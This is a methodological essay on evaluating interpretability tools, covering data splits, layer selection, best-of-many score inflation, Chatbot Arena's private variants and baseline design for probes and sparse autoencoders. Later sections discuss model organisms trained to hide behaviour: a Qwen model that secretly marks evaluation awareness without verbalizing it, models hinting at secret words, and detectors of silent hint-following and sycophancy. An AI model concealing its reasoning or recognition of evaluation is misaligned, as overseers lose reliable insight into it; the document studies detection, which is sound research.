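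Stricter splits don't always lower the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUC by at most 0.003 in five models. Finding out whether a stricter split changes the score requires running the looser split as well.

An average over many cases can also hide the effect of overlap between training and test data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested whether probes could recover what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden process generating a sequence. These beliefs change slowly, so a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median explained variance was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on new sequences. But for one slowly changing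 process, explained variance fell from 0.88 to 0.74, and to 0.64 when the probe was trained on the start of a sequence and tested on the rest. With the stricter splits, accuracy also fell steadily as that kind of process became slower, a trend that the random split had hidden.

### What a split can't fix

If every test-like prompt in a dataset is multiple-choice and every ordinary one is chatty, a probe can learn the format instead of the purpose and will still score well under any grouped split. Noël found that a classifier using only word counts could distinguish the two kinds of prompt in one such dataset with an AUC of 0.993, although the split kept prompts with the same body together. With shuffled labels, the AUC was 0.515. A probe's high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model represents being tested.

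The remedy is to vary purpose and format independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) presents test questions and ordinary requests each in both benchmark and conversational formats. A researcher can then check whether the probe's output tracks purpose or format when the two conflict.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) applied this idea to probes that seem to detect whether a model's answer is correct. A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so Lu selected cases where its judgement was wrong. Directions fitted only on correct and incorrect answers ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged incorrect. This happened in all eight tests that transferred a direction between mathematics and film questions, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The directions seem to follow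 the model's judgement more closely than the truth. Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which its judgements were confident, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

A target word in the prompt is a simpler case of the same problem. If the prompt mentions Italy, finding "Italy" in the middle layers shows only that the model has kept its input. Removing the word may not be enough, because the answer can often be inferred from the remaining text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies methods in which one language model describes another's activations, for example by naming a country's currency. On Llama 3, the better of two such methods answered 64% of questions correctly. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original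 text and the question. On a second model, using only the text and the question scored higher than the better method, 68% to 61%. These questions therefore can't show that the methods reveal anything beyond the prompt.

When the unwanted cue is a number, such as prompt length, researchers can subtract its effect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would solve a programming task before it had written any code. The probe's AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so length could plausibly explain part of the result. Di Cicco used only the training tasks to estimate the linear effect of length on each number in the activation, then subtracted that effect from the activations for both training and test tasks. The AUC fell to 0.842, so most of the signal was not a linear effect of length,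 though it could still come from other clues to a task's difficulty.

### Choosing a layer without using the test set

A researcher who tests a probe at 20 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting one set of splits inside another. With the ten templates, it works like this:

1. Set aside two templates as the outer test.
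2. Divide the other eight into four pairs. For each layer, train on three pairs and score the fourth, rotating until each pair has been scored.
3. Choose the layer with the best average and retrain the probe on all eight templates.
4. Score that probe once on the two templates set aside.
5. Repeat with a new outer pair until every template has been in the outer test, and average the five scores.

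This takes 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 fits to choose the layers and five more for the final probes. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average describes the procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe, not any particular layer.

Di Cicco chose among eight layers in each of 50 random outer splits. The choice was layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, but it made little difference to the score because all the layers performed almost equally well. The published interval of ±0.008 reflects only variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, applied to the 178 tasks that the model solved and the 266 that it didn't, gives roughly ±0.03 for a new set of tasks.

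Fixing the layers in advance takes much less computation. Lu averaged the main results over all layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model, and so did not need to pick a best layer.

### The best of several equal options

Suppose *K* options are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. The best score will exceed the true value by an average of

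*K* × ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*K*−1) d*x*

standard deviations, which is a special case of the formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Here φ(*x*) is the normal density at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a score falls below *x*. For the highest score to be *x*, one of the *K* options has to land there and the other *K* − 1 have to fall below it. A table from the University of Washington gives the values:

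| Options tried | Inflation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

If probes at ten layers all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 200 prompts, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best layer will score about 75% on average, which overstates its accuracy by 5 points. But the errors are correlated, because every layer is scored on the same prompts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. With a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it to 2.2 points.

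When the options really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true differences are also normally distributed, the expected share of the lead that remains on new data equals the generalizability coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.75, an option that scored 8 points above the average should score about 6 points above it on new data. This correction accounts for noise but not for leakage that favours the same option every time.

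Using the variance components from the ideology ratings, Messing simulated a developer who tries several configurations and reports the best. Reporting the best of ten configurations inflated the score by 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Messing writes that the inflation is roughly 40% larger with 27 configurations, but the values in the table give 2.00/1.54 = 1.30, or 30% larger, for a total inflation of about 0.34 points.

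Averaging over judges leaves less noise to exploit. Using three judges instead of one cut the simulated inflation by 30%, while using eight wordings instead of one cut it by 12%. Adding judges helped more because 73% of the exploitable variance came from differences in the judges' overall strictness. Using three judges and five wordings together cut the inflation by 46%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

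Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested several private versions of a model there and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

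It is unclear how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. Their simulations don't settle it either. They write in one passage that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

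Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is about as large as noise would produce. But a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from that noise. The intervals imply a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. Arena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5. The advantage was therefore probably much smaller than 100 points, unless the scores were far less precise than these standard errors suggest.

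Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is a real benefit. But using the same votes to choose a model and to score it inflates the score. If a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the new ones only dilute the inflation. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about three-fifths of it would remain. Calculating the published score from new votes alone would remove it.

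### Benchmark questions in the training data

People often ask the same things, which makes a leaderboard easier to train for even if it gets new questions every day. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They also trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to live votes. The experiment is still good evidence that training on similar prompts can raise a benchmark score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

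To check for this, a researcher can compare a model's scores on old questions and on new ones written after its training. A drop could mean the new questions are harder, so the comparison also needs an older model, trained before either set was written. If the newer model scores 80% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones, while the older model scores 60% and 55%, difficulty probably explains about 5 points of the 15-point drop. The remaining 10 points suggest the newer model had seen some of the old questions, or others very like them.

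## Choosing baselines, and cases where weak ones overstated an effect

The older model in that comparison is a baseline for the difficulty of the new questions. A baseline should have the same data, tuning and freedom to choose among options as the method under test, and should lack only what the claim is about. Any other difference could explain the gap in their scores.

Suppose a researcher claims that SAE features make spam easier to detect. The researcher trains probes on the features with 20 settings, keeps the best, and finds that it beats a probe on the raw activations by three points. If the raw-activation probe was trained only with its default settings, the extra tuning could account for the whole gap. The researcher should try 20 settings for both kinds of probe and choose the best of each on the same validation data.

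### Matching the baseline to the claim

A null baseline shows how well the procedure scores when the structure that the claim describes is absent. A rival baseline is a simpler method for the same task.

| Claim | Baseline | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in the activations represents a concept | Random directions, or directions fitted to shuffled labels | Null |
| SAE features reflect what the model learned | SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model | Null |
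| These connections produce the behaviour | Random circuits of the same size | Null |
| A lens reads a particular word | Other words of the same frequency | Null |
| A probe reveals something the text doesn't | Word counts, or another model that reads only the text | Rival |
| SAE features improve a classifier | A plain linear classifier on the same activations | Rival |
| Finding the behaviour requires looking inside the model | Asking the model directly | Rival |

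Many claims need both kinds of baseline. A probe that beats random directions has found some information in the activations, but if word counts do equally well, the researcher could have got that information from the text alone.

When a few directions carry most of the variation in a model's activations, a direction fitted to shuffled labels is a harder baseline to beat than a random direction. A random direction will largely miss those few, while the shuffled-label direction tends to lie along them because it is the difference between the averages of two arbitrary groups. Lu used both baselines to test the direction associated with a model's judgement of its own answers. The direction still transferred between mathematics and film questions in all four models, even after adjusting for the length of each answer and how likely the model was to produce it.

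### The gap needs its own standard error

A method's score can be steady while its lead over a baseline varies widely. In an invented example, a researcher scores a method on five corpora and compares each score with the average score of 20 random directions, with new directions drawn for each corpus.

| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Corpus 3 | Corpus 4 | Corpus 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
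| Method | 66 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 63 | 65 |
| Random directions | 40 | 55 | 48 | 61 | 46 | 50 |
| Gap | 26 | 9 | 17 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

The method's average has a 95% interval of 63 to 67, but the interval for the gap runs from 5 to 25. The claim is about the gap, so the researcher has to decompose the variance of the gap:

Gap(*c*, *b*) = δ + *G*(*c*) + *B*(*c*, *b*)

Here δ is the average gap, *G* is how much corpus *c* widens or narrows it, and *B* is the effect of random draw *b*. With *n* corpora and *k* fresh draws for each, the variance of the average gap is σ²(*G*)/*n* + σ²(*B*)/(*nk*).

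Suppose the results for single random directions on the same corpus have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 20 draws per corpus, the standard error of the average gap is 3.5, nearly all of it from variation between corpora. With one draw per corpus, it would be 4.4. If the researcher reused one random direction for all five corpora, and its result differed from the random-direction mean by the same amount on each, the standard error would be 6.9, because that difference would not average out.

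Redrawing also shows how unusual the method's score is. Suppose random directions average 50 with a standard deviation of 6, and the method scores 58. With 100 draws, the standard error of the average is 0.6, so the method is clearly better than a typical random direction. But about 9% of random directions would score higher than 58. A researcher who claims to have found a special direction should report that percentage. If none of *k* draws beats the method, the smallest p-value the researcher can report is 1/(*k* + 1), so reaching the 5% level takes at least 19 draws.

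In every redraw, the baseline needs the same freedom of selection as the method. If the method's 58 is the best score from 20 directions, each null score should be the best from 20 random directions. By the formula for the expected best of several equally good options, these null scores would average about 61, which is higher than the method's score.

### Saliency maps and control tasks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made comparison with untrained networks a standard test of explanations. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Researchers had largely judged these maps by eye, so a map that outlined the bird in a photograph looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, but those from a popular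 method called guided backpropagation looked much the same. That method was behaving like an edge detector, which can outline a bird without any training.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of task could have produced some of this similarity. If the object is the only thing in the image, almost any method will highlight it, whether the network is trained or random. A fair test therefore needs images on which a trained network and a random one should give different maps.

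In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a null baseline for probes. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be category 17, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The language model can't have learned these categories, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

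A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Accuracy alone would have favoured the neural network, although memorisation could explain far more of its score. Selectivity doesn't establish that the model uses parts of speech in its own calculations. Establishing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

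### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often cite high explanation scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training began, and others had each weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

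On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with an earlier finding that explanation scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable for single features, but detection scores for trained and random networks were also similar in three of the Pythia models.

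A random network can produce features that are easy to explain because it preserves much of its input. If an activation is a combination of a few word directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a combination of the same words, each with a new direction. An SAE can recover those directions as features that are easy to describe, such as one that responds only to "dog".

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random networks it stayed lower. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also scores 3 bits, but it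 showed a difference that the explanation scores didn't. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average explanation score can't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) point out that saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found "active" regions. If a scan measures 8,000 points and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, about eight will appear active. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternative accounts of what the network is doing.

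This recommendation is sound, but the salmon comparison goes too far in one respect. The salmon had no brain activity, so every region that appeared active was an error. A random network carries information about which word it received, so "responds to the word dog" can correctly describe one of its features. It would still be a mistake to present that feature as evidence of what the model learned in training.

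### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted what the SAE could learn. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

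The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which helps explain how they reached 71% explained variance while recovering only 9% of features. Explained variance gives common features more weight, while the recovery rate counts each feature once. Feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, so the most common 9% of features covered 0.387 powers of ten and accounted for 1 − 10^−0.387, or 59%, of all activity.

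A simpler test, in which all the features were equally common, is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. An SAE design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in that test but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE. One had a decoder fixed at random values, another had a random encoder, and in the "soft-frozen" version each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Editing measures whether changing features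 can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary concludes that the baselines match because frozen SAEs score 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on explanation scores. The probing result is impressive, since one feature from an SAE with a random decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept.

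The evidence that the baselines match on every metric is weaker. The 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues tried five frozen versions, counting different ways of drawing the random values, so choosing the best for each metric gave the baselines more chances to score well than the trained SAE had. Trained SAEs also did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

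With three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be large. For the comparison of 0.69 with 0.72, the standard deviations across seeds imply a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of the random decoder to 8 points in favour of the trained SAE. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so more seeds would have been feasible for one or two key comparisons.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen versions on the same data, use several seeds, and report the gap for each metric separately. The protocol is sensible if researchers also choose the main baseline in advance.

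### When a random baseline is unfair

A random baseline can be too hard to beat if it keeps part of what the claim is about, as the soft-frozen decoder does. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any random starting direction. But a decoder direction can partly represent a feature without reaching it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a given feature has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021, and a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 times that.

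The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot, so its editing score of 0.73 is poor evidence that random directions are good enough. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the score only to 0.68, but a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.31 to a feature, or 15 standard deviations, under that limit.

The fully random decoder is a fairer test. The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The random decoder's gain over 0.5 was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. The editing results from two other layers are uninformative for the same reason. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 there and frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52, so neither kind did much better than no edit.

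Other random baselines are too easy to beat because they remove more than the claim is about. Heap and colleagues included a control that replaced each word with fresh random noise every time it occurred, and explanation scores fell almost to chance. With only this control, a researcher could have concluded that the scores reflect learned concepts, when they may reflect only that the same word produces the same input each time. Random directions that ignore the uneven spread of real activations have the same weakness, as with the chance levels for lenses.

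### SAE probes and ordinary classifiers

Bricken and colleagues (2024) reported that probes trained on SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, repeated the comparison on 113 classification datasets, including ones for recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences.

They compared a researcher who had only ordinary classifiers with one who also had SAE probes. For each dataset, both chose the method with the best validation score and reported its test score. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did not help when some training labels were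 wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

A further experiment shows how a weak baseline could have produced the earlier result. Most probes use only the activation at the last token of a text. Bricken and colleagues' SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and they treated the baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations. This looks like equal treatment, but single numbers in an activation usually have no meaning of their own, so their highest values are a poor summary. A better baseline learns two vectors, *q* and *v*, and scores a text as

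Σ *w*(*t*) × (*x*(*t*) · *v*), where *w* = softmax(*x*(*t*) · *q*).

Here *x*(*t*) is the activation at token *t*. The vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* is an ordinary linear probe.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and whole text | 8.7% |

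More than half of the apparent wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60. With so few wins, the 95% interval for the last percentage runs from about 3% to 20%, so SAE probes may be the better choice for a modest share of tasks.

One result at first seems to favour SAEs. Three language models voted on 1,000 labels from a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and judged 25% of the labels wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the corrected ones. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature did better than both logistic regression and a probe with 128 SAE features.

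However, all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Testing on mislabelled sentences alone also favours classifiers that have learned the labels badly, since guessing would score 50% and reproducing every label would score 0%. A fair baseline would be a simpler linear classifier that fits the original labels only as closely as the single feature does.

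Kantamneni and colleagues note that more work on SAE probes might improve them, and that success at classification is only one measure of an SAE's value. They cite another study in which improved SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, but those baselines used only the last token. They ask researchers to put as much effort into improving baselines as into improving SAEs.

### Detectors that compete with the text

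A detector of hidden behaviour has to beat whatever a reader could learn from the transcript. An independent researcher tested whether a Jacobian lens could detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint in the prompt. The researcher preregistered the analysis, including the margin by which the lens had to beat a classifier based on word counts. On new data, the lens had an AUC of 0.746 and the classifier had 0.690. The difference of 0.056 was smaller than the required margin, so the test didn't establish that the lens was more useful than reading the words. It also didn't establish that the two were equal, because a real but smaller advantage would also have missed the margin.

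For the null baseline in this test, each prompt with a hint had a twin without one, and the twin received the same label. Nothing was hidden in the twins, so the lens should have scored 0.5. It scored 0.591, which the researcher described as chance, but the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes 0.5. The question alone was apparently enough for the lens to predict, to some extent, whether the model would follow a hint. The lens beat guessing by 0.246 on the prompts with hints, and 0.091 of that remained when there was no hint to follow.

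A baseline matched by topic can make an even larger difference. Another independent test examined a lens-based measure meant to show when a model was concealing something to comply with guidelines on subjects such as Taiwan. Prompts about China unrelated to the guidelines produced 89% of the same signal.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a better-labelled test of whether tools can detect when a model recognises that it is being evaluated. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried ten linear probes, 22 readings from a Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They fitted these on the original model, so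 none could learn what the symbol meant. None predicted the symbol reliably.

In this study, a detector could also easily have appeared to succeed by recognising only which dataset a prompt came from. With one set of instructions, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. If the researcher pooled equal numbers of prompts from each of the 16 datasets, a detector that recognised only the dataset would have an AUC of about 0.93. Detectors of evaluation awareness therefore need testing within each dataset, or against a baseline that uses only the dataset to make its predictions.

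A baseline can also have an unfair advantage. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle had an AUC of 0.60 at telling whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. But the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of this behaviour and only asked the oracle a question. The comparison is relevant to someone who has labels, but not to someone looking for a behaviour they haven't seen before. The test also used only 20 prompts. If these count as independent cases, each AUC has a standard error of more than 0.1, so the difference could easily be noise.

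### A secret word that survived the stronger baseline

Natural language autoencoders also use one language model to describe another's activations. The description may only paraphrase the input text, an objection known as text inversion. Li and colleagues warn that it may also add things the describing model already knows.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests these tools on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A natural measure is how often the descriptions contain the secret word. But for one model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions when the secret was some other word. A 60% hit rate for "book" would therefore be only 20 points above its baseline, compared with 60 points for a word that appeared only when it was the secret. The paper found that such false positives were rare for most words but explained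 why "book" and "song" had seemed so easy to detect.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stronger version of this baseline. For each of four base models, the researchers had three copies, each trained to hide a different word. They gave all three copies the same text and described their activations with the same tool, trained only on the base model. The descriptions named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

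The copies differed only in their training, so text inversion can't explain the result. Neither can a habit of naming common words, which would produce the same words for all three copies. Even the lowest hit rate was over four times the highest false-positive rate. The evidence covers only single words that researchers deliberately trained into a model, and only three words per base model. Training more copies with new secret words would show how much the gap depends on the word.
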